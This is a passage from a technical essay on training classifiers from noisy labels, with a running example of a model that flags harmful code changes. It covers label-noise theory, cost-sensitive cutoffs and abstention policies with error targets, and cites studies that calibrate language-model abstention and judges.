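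The recorded answers limit the rates somewhat, because q can never be below b or above 1 − a. If the reviewer always flagged some kinds of change and never flagged others, both rates would have to be zero, and the Bayes classifier would be known regardless of the class sizes. The theorem is best read as applying to data without such extremes.

Bakshi and Maity also give a training method for two classes of equal size. It weights each example by how common the opposite recorded label is, so that the two recorded classes count equally. In their simulation with equal classes, a logistic regression trained this way on 2,500 noisy examples did as well as one trained on true labels. When only 35% of cases were positive, a gap between the two remained even with large samples. They point out that one can't tell from the noisy labels whether the true classes are equal in size, so this has to be known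 from another source.

### Three or more classes

With three or more classes, Bakshi and Maity prove that the Bayes classifier is never identified under their assumptions, even if all classes are equally common. For equally common classes, the proof takes one explanation of the data and renames three true classes in a cycle, so that the first becomes the second, the second the third, and the third the first. Because the classes are the same size, this changes neither the class shares nor the recorded answers, but it does change which true class is most probable for a case.

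The proof limits the noise only by requiring the matrix of labelling probabilities to have a positive determinant. With two classes, this means a + b < 1, but with three it allows a reviewer who usually gives the wrong label. Assuming a mostly accurate reviewer may not solve the problem.

With three classes, noise can change which label is most common even when the reviewer labels most examples of every class correctly. Suppose a company sorts flaws into memory errors, injection flaws and weak cryptography, all equally common. The reviewer labels 80% of each class correctly, but calls the rest of the memory errors injection flaws, the rest of the injection flaws weak cryptography, and the rest of the weak cryptography memory errors. If a flaw with certain features has a 0.42 probability of being a memory error, 0.40 of being an injection flaw and 0.18 of being weak cryptography, the reviewer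 will give those labels with probabilities 0.372, 0.404 and 0.224. The most common label is then "injection flaw", although a memory error is more likely. A perfect reviewer would give the same labels if the true probabilities were 0.372, 0.404 and 0.224, and the three classes would still be equally common overall, so the labels and the overall class frequencies can't show whether noise has changed the order.

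### When the noise keeps the order

A company may only need to know which changes are riskier than others. Under class-conditional noise, q rises linearly with p, so sorting changes by q also sorts them by p.

Pfahler, Bunse and Morik (2021), in *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification*, relied on this to separate gamma rays from hadrons, particles that trigger the same telescope cameras. They had no true labels for real recordings, so they labelled a recording positive if it came from the patch of sky around a known gamma-ray source and negative if it came from a background patch. Their example, the FACT telescope, has five background patches of the same size as the source patch. Hadrons arrive from every direction, so about one in six is wrongly labelled positive. The miss rate for gamma rays is unknown. If it were 0.7, q would run from about 0.17 to 0.3, and a cutoff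 of one half would find no gamma rays, although the ranking would be intact.

Pfahler and colleagues say the only difficulty under such noise is finding the decision threshold. They chose the threshold at which the source stood out from the background with the greatest statistical significance, and they report results on a par with classifiers trained on simulated true labels. A code-review company has no equivalent of the empty sky to use as a background.

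The noise can also keep the order when the flip rates vary between cases. Menon and colleagues prove this in Proposition 7 for monotone noise, in which both rates are highest around the point where p passes one half.

The reason is easiest to see when the two rates are equal and the flip rate f is a smooth function of p. The slope of q against p is then

(1 − 2f) + (1 − 2p)f′

where f′ is the slope of f. The first term is positive because f is below one half. The second term is never negative, because f does not fall while p is below one half and does not rise while p is above it. So q always increases with p.

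The definition of monotone noise also requires that the miss rate minus the false-alarm rate never increases as the score that ranks the cases rises. The result fails without this condition. Suppose the reviewer never misses a flaw, and falsely flags 40% of the harmless changes whose p is at most one half but none of those whose p is higher. This satisfies the rest of the definition, but a change with p = 0.49 has q of about 0.69, while one with p = 0.51 has q = 0.51, so their order is reversed. If the reviewer instead missed 40% of the harmful changes in the lower group and raised no false alarms, the change with p = 0.49 would have q of about 0.29. This is below 0.51, so the order would be right.

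Although all three reviewers in the table above rank the changes identically, the right cutoff for 90% runs from 0.46 to 0.90.

### When symmetric noise changes the order

Symmetric noise keeps each case on its own side of one half, but it can still change the order of cases on the same side. Suppose one kind of change has p = 0.9 and is so intricate that the reviewer gets 30% of such changes wrong. Its q is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66. Another kind has p = 0.7 and is simple enough that the reviewer is never wrong, so its q is 0.70. The riskier change now ranks lower because noise puts its q 0.24 below its p, which is more than the 0.20 difference in risk between the two.

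The pattern would be worse if attackers hid their most harmful changes most carefully. Menon and colleagues consider a flip rate equal to half of p. The noisy posterior q is then p(3/2 − p), which peaks at about 0.56 when p is 0.75 and falls towards one half as p approaches 1. A change with p = 0.95 ranks below one with p = 0.6, so a company that started at the top of the list would reach some of its most dangerous changes late.

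A real student also makes ranking errors of its own. One usually measures these with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. For monotone noise, Menon and colleagues bound how far a student falls short of the best possible AUC on clean labels. The bound is its shortfall on noisy labels multiplied by

q̄(1 − q̄) / [π(1 − π)(1 − r)]

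where r is the largest value of a + b on any case. With 10% harmful changes and the reviewer who misses 30% and falsely flags 5%, the multiplier is about 1.7. With 1% harmful changes it is about 8.3. So when harmful changes are rare, a small ranking error on the reviewer's labels can hide a much larger one on the true labels.

### When the flip rates depend on both the case and the label

The least restrictive assumption lets a and b differ from each other and vary between cases. According to Im and Grigas, no method can then guarantee an expected excess error below ρ/16, where ρ is an upper limit on a + b for every case. If ρ is 0.4, that is 2.5 percentage points.

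Their proof uses three kinds of case. In terms of code changes, one kind is certainly harmful, another is certainly harmless, and the third is ambiguous. With ρ = 0.4, there are two possibilities for the ambiguous kind:

- It is harmful 62.5% of the time, and the reviewer misses 20% of the harmful changes but raises no false alarms.
- It is harmful 37.5% of the time, and the reviewer misses nothing but falsely flags 20% of the harmless changes.

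In both situations, the reviewer records exactly half of the ambiguous changes as harmful, so any method has to guess which situation it is in. A wrong guess raises its error rate on these changes from 37.5% to 62.5%.

The proof includes cases that are certain to make the result stronger. Under class-conditional noise, a company could learn the two flip rates from these cases and apply them to every other change. Here, the company can't infer the rates on the ambiguous cases from the rates on the certain ones.

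This does not contradict the one-half theorem, because the noise in both situations is one-sided. Under symmetric noise, a q of exactly one half can only come from a p of exactly one half, where both answers are equally likely to be right. Im and Grigas note that learning remains possible when the flip rate depends only on the case. The problem also arises when q is not exactly one half. A q of 0.44 could come from a perfect reviewer and a p of 0.44, or from the reviewer in the earlier example and a p of 0.6.

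Im and Grigas also prove that, given enough data, a model that minimises its errors on the noisy labels has an excess error of at most 3ρ compared with the best classifier it can represent. They conclude that, without further assumptions, no method can improve on how this error scales with the noise. But 3ρ is 48 times ρ/16, so the actual excess error could be anything from slight to severe.

### What evidence could show that the rates are equal

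A company that relies on the one-half result needs evidence that the reviewer's two error rates are equal, and one noisy label per item can't provide it. Any set of recorded answers is consistent with symmetric noise, because a perfect reviewer, whose error rates are both zero, could have produced it. Unequal rates usually fit the same answers too, so the answers can't confirm that the noise is symmetric.

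The same reasoning applies to tests of whether noise is class-conditional. Im and Grigas cite a test by Chen and colleagues (2021) as evidence that real datasets violate this assumption. Labels with no noise also satisfy the assumption, so any such test must use something besides the recorded labels.

More verdicts on each change help only if they are kept separate. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) discusses averaging several noisy labels into one "soft" label, which reduces the random scatter but leaves the underlying corruption in place. Two separate verdicts are not enough to test symmetry, because if equally reliable reviewers err independently, there is always a single flip rate that matches how often they disagree and a p that matches how often they say "harmful". Three independent verdicts are generally enough to work out p, the miss rate and the false-alarm rate. Independence is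 a strong assumption, though, because a well-hidden flaw may fool all three reviewers.

The *SecDrift* reviewers disagreed on 15 of 90 programs, which illustrates the problem with having two verdicts per program. They would disagree about that often if each independently misjudged about 9% of secure programs and 9% of insecure ones. But they would disagree just as often if every program were secure and each reviewer independently flagged about 9% of them as insecure, whatever the reviewers' miss rate.

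An outside estimate of the base rate can sometimes show that the noise is not symmetric. Under symmetric noise, p is at most q whenever q is below one half. So if q is below one half for every kind of change, the true share of harmful changes can't exceed the recorded share. Suppose that condition holds and the reviewer records 2% of changes as harmful, but later incidents reveal that at least 4% were. Then the noise is not symmetric, and the reviewer missed at least half of the harmful changes.

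The way labels were collected sometimes shows what kind of noise they have. Blanchard and colleagues worked on distinguishing neutrons from gamma rays in a radiation detector. A strong gamma-ray source gives nearly pure examples of gamma rays, but the reactions that produce neutrons also produce gamma rays, so perhaps half of the pulses labelled "neutron" are wrong. The noise is therefore not symmetric.

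The most direct evidence comes from testing the reviewer on both changes known to be harmful and changes known to be harmless. Studies of code review often cover only one kind of error. Braz and colleagues planted vulnerabilities, so their detection rates measure misses but not false alarms. METR's maintainers re-reviewed changes that projects had already merged, which shows how often a second review overturns an approval, but not how often it overturns a rejection.

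An audit also has to compare the two error rates for each kind of change, because noise is symmetric only if the rates match for individual cases. A reviewer might miss 30% of flaws and falsely flag 5% of harmless changes in one part of the code, but miss 5% and falsely flag 30% in another. With equal numbers of audited changes from each part, both rates would average 17.5%, but the correct cutoff would be 0.375 in the first part and 0.625 in the second.

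Equal error rates in a small audit are weak evidence that the true rates are equal. Suppose the company tests the reviewer on 100 harmful and 100 harmless changes of one kind, and the reviewer gets 10 of each wrong. The 95% margin of error on the difference between the two rates is about 8 percentage points. The right cutoff moves by half the difference, so for this kind of change it could be anywhere from about 0.46 to 0.54.

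## Flagging when one mistake costs more than the other

If missing a harmful change costs far more than raising a false alarm, the company should flag many changes that are probably harmless. Its cutoff on the clean posterior should be below one half, and the two costs determine how far below.

### Deriving the cutoff from the two costs

Let c_FP be the cost of flagging a harmless change and c_FN the cost of passing a harmful one, and let correct decisions cost nothing. A change with clean posterior p costs (1 − p)c_FP on average if the company flags it, and p × c_FN if the company passes it. Flagging is cheaper when

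p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

If a missed harmful change costs nine times as much as a false alarm, the cutoff is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1.

Correct decisions usually cost something too, because a specialist spends time reading every flagged change, harmful or not. In this case, *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) bases the cutoff on how much more the wrong decision costs than the right one on the same change. If reading a change costs 1 and missing a flaw costs 10, passing a harmful change costs 9 more than flagging it, and flagging a harmless change costs 1 more than passing it. The cutoff is again 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1.

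The costs can also differ from case to case. In Elkan's example of card payments, refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20. Approving a legitimate payment earns 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. The bank should refuse a $100 payment if the probability of fraud exceeds about 0.155, but should refuse a $1,000 payment if it exceeds about 0.038. The costs of mistakes would also differ between a change to a login system and a change to a help page, so a company may need many cutoffs.

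### What the choice costs when q is 0.2

In this example, the changes have a noisy posterior of 0.2, a false alarm costs 1, and a miss costs 9. The table gives the average cost per change under the two explanations of the data described earlier.

| Explanation | Cost of flagging | Cost of passing |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect reviewer, p = 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Clear-cut changes, p = 0 | 1 | 0 |

Which choice is cheaper depends on which of the two explanations is right, and more labels from the same reviewer would not settle that. The cheaper choice switches at a flip rate of 12.5%, where p is exactly 0.1, so the company has to judge whether the reviewer gets more or less than one in eight of these changes wrong.

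One option is to assign a probability to each possible flip rate. Both expected costs are linear in p, so only the average estimate of p matters. If the two explanations are equally likely, that average is 0.1 and both choices have an expected cost of 0.9. Judging one explanation even slightly more likely would then settle the decision, but the evidence for that judgment has to come from something other than the labels.

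A company that would rather not guess could limit its largest avoidable cost. Under symmetric noise, p lies between 0 and q for these changes. Flagging a change unnecessarily wastes at most 1, while passing it can cost up to 10q − 1 more than flagging it. The second amount is larger when q exceeds 0.2, so flagging only above 0.2 keeps the avoidable cost to at most 1 per change. This rule is cautious, but it doesn't always give the lowest cost. If the reviewer is perfect, the rule wrongly passes every change with p between 0.1 and 0.2.

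### Which way the error goes

A company that ignores the noise applies the cutoff of 0.1 directly to the student's confidence. Under symmetric noise, q is below 0.1 only if p is too, so with an ideal student the only mistakes are unnecessary flags.

There can be many of those. If the reviewer mislabels 10% of every kind of change, q is 0.1 + 0.8p, which is above 0.1 for any change that carries any risk. If 900 of 1,000 changes have a 0.5% chance of being harmful and the other 100 have a 20% chance, flagging only the riskier 100 would cost about 121 on average, and flagging nothing would cost about 221. But the noisy posteriors of the two groups are 0.104 and 0.26, so the company flags all 1,000, at an average cost of about 976.

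Building the costs into training does not avoid this. The usual way is to minimise a weighted error, in which each miss counts for more than each false alarm. Tripathi and Hemachandra (2019), in *Cost Sensitive Learning in the Presence of Symmetric Label Noise*, ask whether this still gives the lowest clean cost when every label has the same probability f of being flipped. They show that it does not. For a cutoff t, the best classifier on the noisy data flags a change when

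p > (t − f)/(1 − 2f)

If f is larger than t, the right-hand side is negative and the classifier flags everything. In their example, every case has a clean posterior of 0.2, the cutoff is 0.25 and the flip rate is 0.3. A classifier trained on clean labels passes every case, at an average cost of 0.15 on their scale. The noise raises the posterior to 0.38, so a classifier trained on noisy labels flags every case, at an average cost of 0.2. (The distribution they write down separates the two classes completely, so it does not give a posterior of 0.2, but any group of look-alike cases with that posterior gives the same result.) A second example, with three data points, shows that the problem remains when the classifier can only place a single cutoff on one feature.

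A reviewer who mostly misses flaws causes the opposite error. If they miss 30% of harmful changes and never raise a false alarm, q is 0.7p. A change with p = 0.13 then has q = 0.091, so the company passes it, at an average cost of 1.17. Flagging it would have cost 0.87 on average. The right cutoff on q is 0.07.

If the reviewer has miss rate a and false-alarm rate b, the right cutoff on q is b + (1 − a − b)t. This is below t when a/b is greater than c_FN/c_FP, and in that case a company that uses t as its cutoff flags too little. For example, if a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm, the company flags too little when the reviewer's miss rate is more than nine times their false-alarm rate, and too much when it is less.

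| Reviewer | Right cutoff on q | Changes flagged by using 0.1 on q |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 0.1 | p above 0.1 |
| Gets 10% of each class wrong | 0.18 | p above 0 |
| Misses 30%, falsely flags 5% | 0.115 | p above 0.077 |
| Misses 30%, falsely flags none | 0.07 | p above 0.143 |
| Misses 60%, falsely flags 2% | 0.058 | p above 0.21 |

The last two rows probably describe reviewers who are not looking for security flaws, so a company that trains on ordinary code reviews should worry more about missed flags than it would in the symmetric case.

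If a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss, perhaps because the company automatically blocks flagged changes, the cutoff on p is 0.9. Symmetric noise then leads to missed flags instead of unnecessary ones.

### Correcting the cutoff when the error rates are known

A company that knows both of the reviewer's error rates can correct for them. *Cost-Sensitive Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2018) gives two methods for doing this, assuming class-conditional noise with known rates.

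One method reweights the two kinds of recorded label. For a cutoff of 0.1 and clean labels, a "harmful" label should count nine times as much as a "harmless" one. With noisy labels, the weights should match the corrected cutoff on q instead. For the reviewer who gets 10% of each class wrong, that cutoff is 0.18, so a "harmful" label should count 0.82/0.18, or about 4.6, times as much. For the reviewer who misses 30% and raises no false alarms, the ratio is about 13.3. Natarajan and colleagues prove that with these weights, the average cost on noisy labels equals the average clean cost times 1 − a − b, plus a constant that does not depend on the classifier, so any classifier that minimises one cost also minimises the other.

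The other method corrects the penalty on each example. Let L₁ be the penalty for the student's output if the change is harmful, and L₀ the penalty if it is harmless. The corrected penalties are

- for a recorded "harmful": [(1 − b)L₁ − aL₀]/(1 − a − b)
- for a recorded "harmless": [(1 − a)L₀ − bL₁]/(1 − a − b)

A truly harmless change gets the first penalty with probability b and the second with probability 1 − b. The L₁ terms cancel in the average, leaving L₀. Similarly, a truly harmful change gets L₁ on average. With enough data, a flexible student trained on the corrected log loss would therefore output p instead of q, which suits a company whose cutoff varies between changes.

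The correction makes training more sensitive to chance when data are limited. The main term in Natarajan and colleagues' error bound for this method grows with 1/(1 − a − b). This factor is about 1.5 for the reviewer who misses 30% and falsely flags 5%, but 10 for one who misses 60% and falsely flags 30%.

A simpler option is to leave training alone and correct the cutoff afterwards. For clean labels, Elkan recommends training on the data as they are, then applying the cutoff to the estimated probabilities. With noisy labels, the company would train the student to estimate q, then flag changes where q exceeds b + (1 − a − b)t. This still requires both rates, but the false-alarm rate matters more when the cutoff is low. At a cutoff of 0.1, an error of one percentage point in the false-alarm rate moves the right cutoff on q by 0.9 points, while the same error in the miss rate moves it by only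 0.1 points.

Suppose the company believes its reviewer misses 30% of flaws and falsely flags 5% of harmless changes, but the true false-alarm rate is 2%. It will use a cutoff of 0.115 on q and pass every change with p up to about 0.14. A company with a low cutoff therefore needs, most of all, an accurate estimate of the false-alarm rate, which it can get by checking the reviewer on changes known to be harmless.

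Natarajan and colleagues suggest estimating the rates from domain knowledge or with a separate statistical method. Liu and Tao (2014), in *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting*, estimate b from the lowest q in the data, since q is never below b. The two are equal if some kind of change is certainly harmless. If every kind of change carries some risk, the lowest q is higher than b, and a company that relies on it will set its cutoff too high and miss flaws.

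All these corrections assume that the two rates are the same for every change. If they vary, the company needs separate rates for each kind of change, even when the noise is symmetric.

### Schemes that use no noise rate

Tripathi and Hemachandra propose two ways to account for costs under uniform noise without knowing the flip rate. Neither can work in general. In their example, p is 0.2 and the flip rate is 0.3, which produces the same data as a group of cases with p = 0.38 and clean labels. At a cutoff of 0.25, the company should flag the clean group and pass the noisy one. But because the data are the same, any scheme that correctly flags the clean group will also flag the noisy one.

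Their first scheme trains a linear model with a squared penalty that weights the two classes by cost. To handle classes of unequal size, they add a parameter, γ, and tune it on the noisy data. They claim that uniform noise multiplies the best linear model by 1 − 2f and so leaves its decisions unchanged. But their proof weights each example by its true label, whereas training can only use the recorded one. Another of their examples contradicts the claim. The best output for every case is −0.21 on clean data but 0.37 on noisy data, so the decision reverses. A constant output is already a linear model, so using only linear models does not prevent the reversal, at least when the training penalty on large weights is small.

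The second scheme uses Elkan's theorem on resampling. Keeping only one in nine of the negative examples makes a cutoff of one half act like a cutoff of 0.1. Tripathi and Hemachandra do this with the recorded labels and then rely on symmetric noise leaving the cutoff of one half unchanged. But discarding examples by their recorded label makes the noise asymmetric. If the reviewer wrongly records 10 of 100 harmless changes as harmful, the resampling keeps all 10 of those labels but only 10 of the 90 correct ones, so half of the remaining labels are wrong. A student trained on them would score these harmless changes at exactly one half and anything riskier above it. The resampled cutoff of one half is therefore equivalent to the uncorrected cutoff of 0.1 on q.

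Tripathi and Hemachandra acknowledge that the second scheme may not achieve the right clean cost, and they defend it with test results. They added 20% or 40% uniform noise to the training labels of four public datasets, tested on clean labels and repeated each test ten times. On a diabetes dataset with 40% noise, their linear scheme was 71% accurate, compared with 65% and 66% for the two methods of Natarajan and colleagues, which use the true noise rate. The resampling scheme was less reliable. On a breast cancer dataset with 40% noise, it was 45% to 54% accurate, depending on how it estimated q. Always predicting the more common class would have been about 71% accurate.

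These results provide little evidence about a cutoff chosen from costs, because the main comparisons use accuracy and the average of the accuracies on the two classes. The best cutoffs on p for these measures are one half and the base rate, and uniform noise doesn't change which cases lie above either one. Tripathi and Hemachandra also report weighted costs, which they describe as comparable to those of a standard classifier trained on clean data. However, their formula for the weighted cost includes γ, so tuning γ changes the measure as well as the classifier.

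A further test of the tuning used a liver dataset with classes of nearly equal size and a cutoff of 0.25. With γ fixed at 1, the resampling scheme's accuracy was 68% at 20% noise, 55% at 30% and 51% at 40%. Flagging everything would also have given 51%, and the theory predicts that the scheme will flag everything once the flip rate exceeds 0.25. Tuning γ to 0.5, which moves the cutoff on q from 0.25 to 0.4, raised the accuracy at 30% noise to 88%.

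The higher cutoff worked because the true label in this dataset depends only on whether one of the inputs exceeds 3. Every clean posterior is therefore 0 or 1, and with 30% noise every noisy posterior is 0.3 or 0.7, so any cutoff between those values separates the classes perfectly. If some cases were ambiguous, different cutoffs in that range would flag different cases, and you could not tell from the noisy labels used for tuning which cutoff matched the costs.

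## Abstaining under a reject cost, an error target or a review budget

A student model can leave doubtful cases unanswered, and the company has to decide how doubtful a case must be before the student does so. The company can assign a fixed cost to each unanswered case, cap the error rate on the cases the student answers, or limit the unanswered cases to the number that people have time to review.

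Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that the best policy has the same form under a reject cost, an error target or a review budget. The student gives the Bayes classifier's answer when the chance that this answer is wrong is below a cutoff, and abstains when it is above. If many cases fall exactly on the cutoff, the student may have to choose at random which of them to answer. When both kinds of error count equally, the chance of a wrong answer is the smaller of p and 1 − p. The cutoff is determined differently in each of the three situations, so label noise harms each one differently.

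| What the company fixes | Where the cutoff comes from | What the company needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| The cost of abstaining | It equals that cost | Whether each case's p passes two given values |
| The error rate on answered cases | An average over the answered cases | The true error rate on those cases |
| The number of reviews | The point where the reviews run out | The order of the cases, from least to most certain |

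### A fixed cost for abstaining

Let a wrong answer cost 1, a right answer cost nothing and an abstention cost d, where d is below one half. Answering "harmful" costs 1 − p on average and answering "harmless" costs p, so the better answer costs 1 minus the larger of p and 1 − p. Answering is worthwhile if this is no more than d:

answer only if max(p, 1 − p) ≥ 1 − d

This is Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow published in 1970. With d = 0.1, the student should answer "harmful" when p is at least 0.9 and "harmless" when p is at most 0.1, and abstain in between.

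Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2021) show in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* that Chow's rule amounts to two cost-sensitive decisions of the kind used for flagging, one with its cutoff at d and the other at 1 − d. The student answers "harmful" if p passes both cutoffs and "harmless" if it passes neither, and it abstains if p passes only the lower one. They see an advantage in not having to estimate p itself. When d is 0.2, for instance, the student answers "harmful" whether p is 0.88 or 0.96.

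Noisy labels remove most of that advantage. With a reject cost of d, the decision boundaries lie where the true class probability equals d and 1 − d, and neither can be located from labels with symmetric noise if the flip rates are unknown. The boundaries coincide at one half only when d is one half, and then abstaining never lowers the expected cost.

If every label has the same known chance f of being flipped, the cutoffs on q are f + (1 − 2f)d and f + (1 − 2f)(1 − d). For d = 0.1 and f = 0.2, they are 0.26 and 0.74. The noisy posterior always lies between 0.2 and 0.8, so a company that applies 0.1 and 0.9 directly to an ideal student's confidence will abstain on everything. Suppose 900 of 1,000 changes each have a 1% chance of being harmful and the other 100 each have a 40% chance. Answering the 900 and abstaining on the rest costs 19 on average. Abstaining on all 1,000 costs 100, the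 same as having no student.

The next table gives the right cutoffs for d = 0.1 and several reviewers, along with the result of using 0.1 and 0.9 anyway.

| Reviewer | Answer "harmless" if q is below | Answer "harmful" if q is above | Result of using 0.1 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 0.1 | 0.9 | Correct |
| Gets 20% of each class wrong | 0.26 | 0.74 | Never answers |
| Misses 30%, falsely flags 5% | 0.115 | 0.635 | Answers "harmless" if p is below 0.077, never "harmful" |
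| Misses 30%, falsely flags none | 0.07 | 0.63 | Answers "harmless" if p is below 0.143, never "harmful" |

The last row is the worrying one, because the student passes some changes on which it should have abstained. Under symmetric noise, an ideal student's only fault is that it abstains too often, because p is always at least as far from one half as q.

Even under uniform noise, real students can instead answer too often. Charoenphakdee and colleagues flipped a random 25% of the training labels and tried reject costs from 0.1 to 0.4 on ten datasets, five of them with two classes. In the two-class tests, some methods had a higher average loss than rejecting every case would have given, which is possible only if the error rate on the answered cases exceeds the reject cost. With 25% of labels flipped, an ideal student's confidence in these tests never exceeds 0.75, so it would have answered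 nothing at reject costs of 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2.

The method that did best in most of the noisy tests trains the two decisions with the sigmoid loss, whose penalties for the two labels add up to a constant. This doesn't correct the cutoff. With uniform flips, training for the upper cutoff gives true positives a weight proportional to d − f, which is negative when the flip rate f exceeds the reject cost d. At the three lowest costs, then, a model trained with the sigmoid loss would also reject everything if it reached its theoretical optimum. The method may have beaten the others at those costs mainly by rejecting more.

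### A limit on the error rate

Many companies would find it hard to set a cost for each abstention but easier to require that at most 2% of the student's answers be wrong. The error rate on answered cases is the selective risk, and the share of cases answered is the coverage. The aim is to maximize coverage while keeping the selective risk within the target.

An error target of 2% can allow answers that a reject cost of 0.02 would rule out. Suppose the student has a 1% chance of being wrong on each of 900 changes and an 11% chance on each of another 100. With a reject cost of 0.02, it should abstain on the 100. With an error target of 2%, it may answer all 1,000, because the expected 20 errors are 2% of the answers. Franc and colleagues show that the cutoff on the chance of error is never below the error target, and is often well above it, because low-risk answers bring down the average error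 rate.

The target also holds only for the mix of cases used to set the cutoff. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) set a cutoff on science questions, one third of them hard, and tested it on a mix where half were hard. For one model, the error rate exceeded the 10% limit in 47% of trials.

The denominator in "two percent of answers" also matters. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) distinguishes selective risk, the share of answers that are wrong, from marginal risk, which counts wrong answers as a share of all cases, answered or not. A student that answers a quarter of all changes and gets 4% of those wrong has a selective risk of 4% and a marginal risk of 1%.

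To choose the cutoff, the company would normally take held-out cases with labels, count how often the student's answers disagree with them, and lower the coverage until the disagreement falls within the target. If the labels are noisy, it is counting the wrong thing. Let e be the true error rate on the answered cases, and suppose the reviewer mislabels each of them with probability f, whether or not the student is right. The student disagrees with the recorded label when it is wrong and the label is right, or when it is right and the label is wrong:

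measured error = e(1 − f) + (1 − e)f = f + (1 − 2f)e

If 10% of labels are flipped, a true error rate of 2% is measured as 11.6%. Even a perfect student would appear to be wrong 10% of the time, so no cutoff will appear to meet a 2% target. A marginal target is a little more forgiving because it counts errors on answered cases as a share of all cases. If that target were 2%, the company could answer up to a fifth of all cases, provided the student made no mistakes on them.

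A company can correct for the reviewer's flips only if it knows f. In this example, it would raise the target for measured error from 2% to 11.6%. Even a one-point error in f can make the student miss its 2% target. If the measured error is 11.6% and the true flip rate is 9% instead of 10%, the student is wrong 3.2% of the time. If the flip rate is 11%, the student is wrong 0.8% of the time.

Checking an error rate with noisy labels also takes more data. With clean labels, about 200 answered cases are enough to distinguish a true error rate of 2% from one of 4%, if the gap must be two standard errors. With 10% of labels flipped, those rates appear as 11.6% and 13.2%, and distinguishing them takes about 1,600 cases.

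### Two experiments with noisy calibration labels

Salem and colleagues tested how label noise affects an error target, using three small language models and 1,172 multiple-choice science questions from the ARC Challenge benchmark. In each of 500 trials, they split the questions at random into a calibration half and a test half. The model answered a question only if the probability it gave its chosen option met a cutoff. The researchers used the calibration half to find the most permissive cutoff at which an upper confidence limit on the error rate stayed within 10%. To add noise, they flipped 1%, 5% or 10% of the calibration labels at random. The results for Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters, were as follows.

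| Calibration labels flipped | Share of questions answered | Error rate on answered questions | Trials with an error rate above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9% | 7.0% | 11% |
| 1% | 83.0% | 6.5% | 6% |
| 5% | 56.6% | 2.8% | 0% |
| 10% | 8.5% | 0.2% | 0% |

The experiment seems to describe an ordinary single cutoff, although Salem and colleagues present it as a test of their own method, which sets separate cutoffs for groups of questions. The figures without noise match those they report elsewhere for a single cutoff, whereas their own method answered only 47.8% of questions without noise.

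The formula for measured error explains the pattern. If we treat the flips as two-way, the measured error at the chosen cutoffs is 7.0% with no noise, 7.4% with 1% and 7.5% with 5%. The method held disagreement with the recorded labels roughly steady, so the true error had to fall as the noise rose. At 10% flips, the noise alone accounts for all the error the target allows. The method still answered 8.5% of questions on average, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points across trials, which suggests that most trials answered almost nothing and a few answered more because they happened to draw favorable calibration labels.

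*SCOPE* (2026) reports a larger experiment of the same kind. Four language models judge which of two answers is better and abstain when their confidence is too low. The calibration labels are human preferences or similar verdicts. The experimenters flipped up to 20% of them at random and kept the test labels clean. The target was again 10%. On the RewardBench benchmark, Qwen-32B decided 98% of the pairs when the calibration labels were clean, 82% with 5% flips, 15% with 10% flips and none with 15% flips. With 20% flips, no judge decided more than 0.4% of the pairs on any of the three benchmarks.

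According to *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026), some calibration methods put an upper bound on the error rate that holds with high probability, while others control it only on average, which leaves less of a safety margin. *SCOPE* controls it only on average, so its measured error should be close to the 10% target, which allows a closer check of the arithmetic. With 5% of labels flipped, the formula gives a true error of (0.10 − 0.05)/0.9, or 5.6%. Across the twelve combinations of judge and benchmark, the true error was between 4.6% and 5.6%.

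### Whether noise always errs on the safe side

Salem and colleagues conclude that label noise makes the method more conservative and no less safe, and *SCOPE* describes extra abstention as the desirable way to fail under realistic labelling errors. Einbinder, Bates and colleagues had made a similar argument in *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise* (2022) about conformal prediction, which uses held-out labels to build a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. They argued that such sets still cover the true answer unless the noise is adversarially designed, and that correcting for noise is usually unnecessary.

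Random flips were almost certain to produce this result, though. A wrong label either marks a correct answer as wrong or agrees with a wrong answer, so that the mistake isn't counted. The measured error on answered cases is too low only if the second happens more often than the first. If flips affect all cases equally and the student is right more than half the time, correct answers outnumber mistakes, so on average the flips add more errors to the count than they remove. The experiments confirm this for uniform noise, but human labeling errors are seldom spread so evenly.

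When the reviewer and the student share errors, the measured error rate can be too low. Suppose the student answers 1,000 changes and gets 80 wrong. Sixty of the 80 contain a kind of flaw that the reviewer never notices, and the student, trained on that reviewer's labels, calls those changes harmless too. On everything else the reviewer errs 1% of the time. The company will count about 20 real mistakes, plus about 9 correct answers that the reviewer marked as wrong. It will report an error rate of 2.9% when the true rate is 8%, and with a target of 3% it would approve the cutoff.

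The same amount of label noise can therefore either lower the true error or let a higher one pass. In the *SCOPE* experiment, 5% random flips brought the true error down to about 5%. If the recorded preferences had instead been wrong on 5% of the decided pairs, each time matching a mistake by the judge, a true error of 15% would have been measured as 10% and passed. Something similar could happen if human raters and the judge both favour the longer of two answers.

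One-sided errors have a similar effect when the company uses the student mainly to pass changes unread. Suppose 10% of the changes it passes are harmful. If the reviewer misses 30% of flaws and never raises a false alarm, only 7% of the passed changes are labeled "harmful", and the student looks safer than it is. If the reviewer also falsely flags 5% of harmless changes, the measured rate rises to 11.5%, and the student looks less safe than it is. When the true error rate is lower, fewer false alarms are enough to cause this reversal, because almost all the passed changes are harmless and could be wrongly flagged. At a true rate of 1%, a reviewer who misses 30% of flaws makes the student look too safe only if the false-alarm rate is below about 0.3%.

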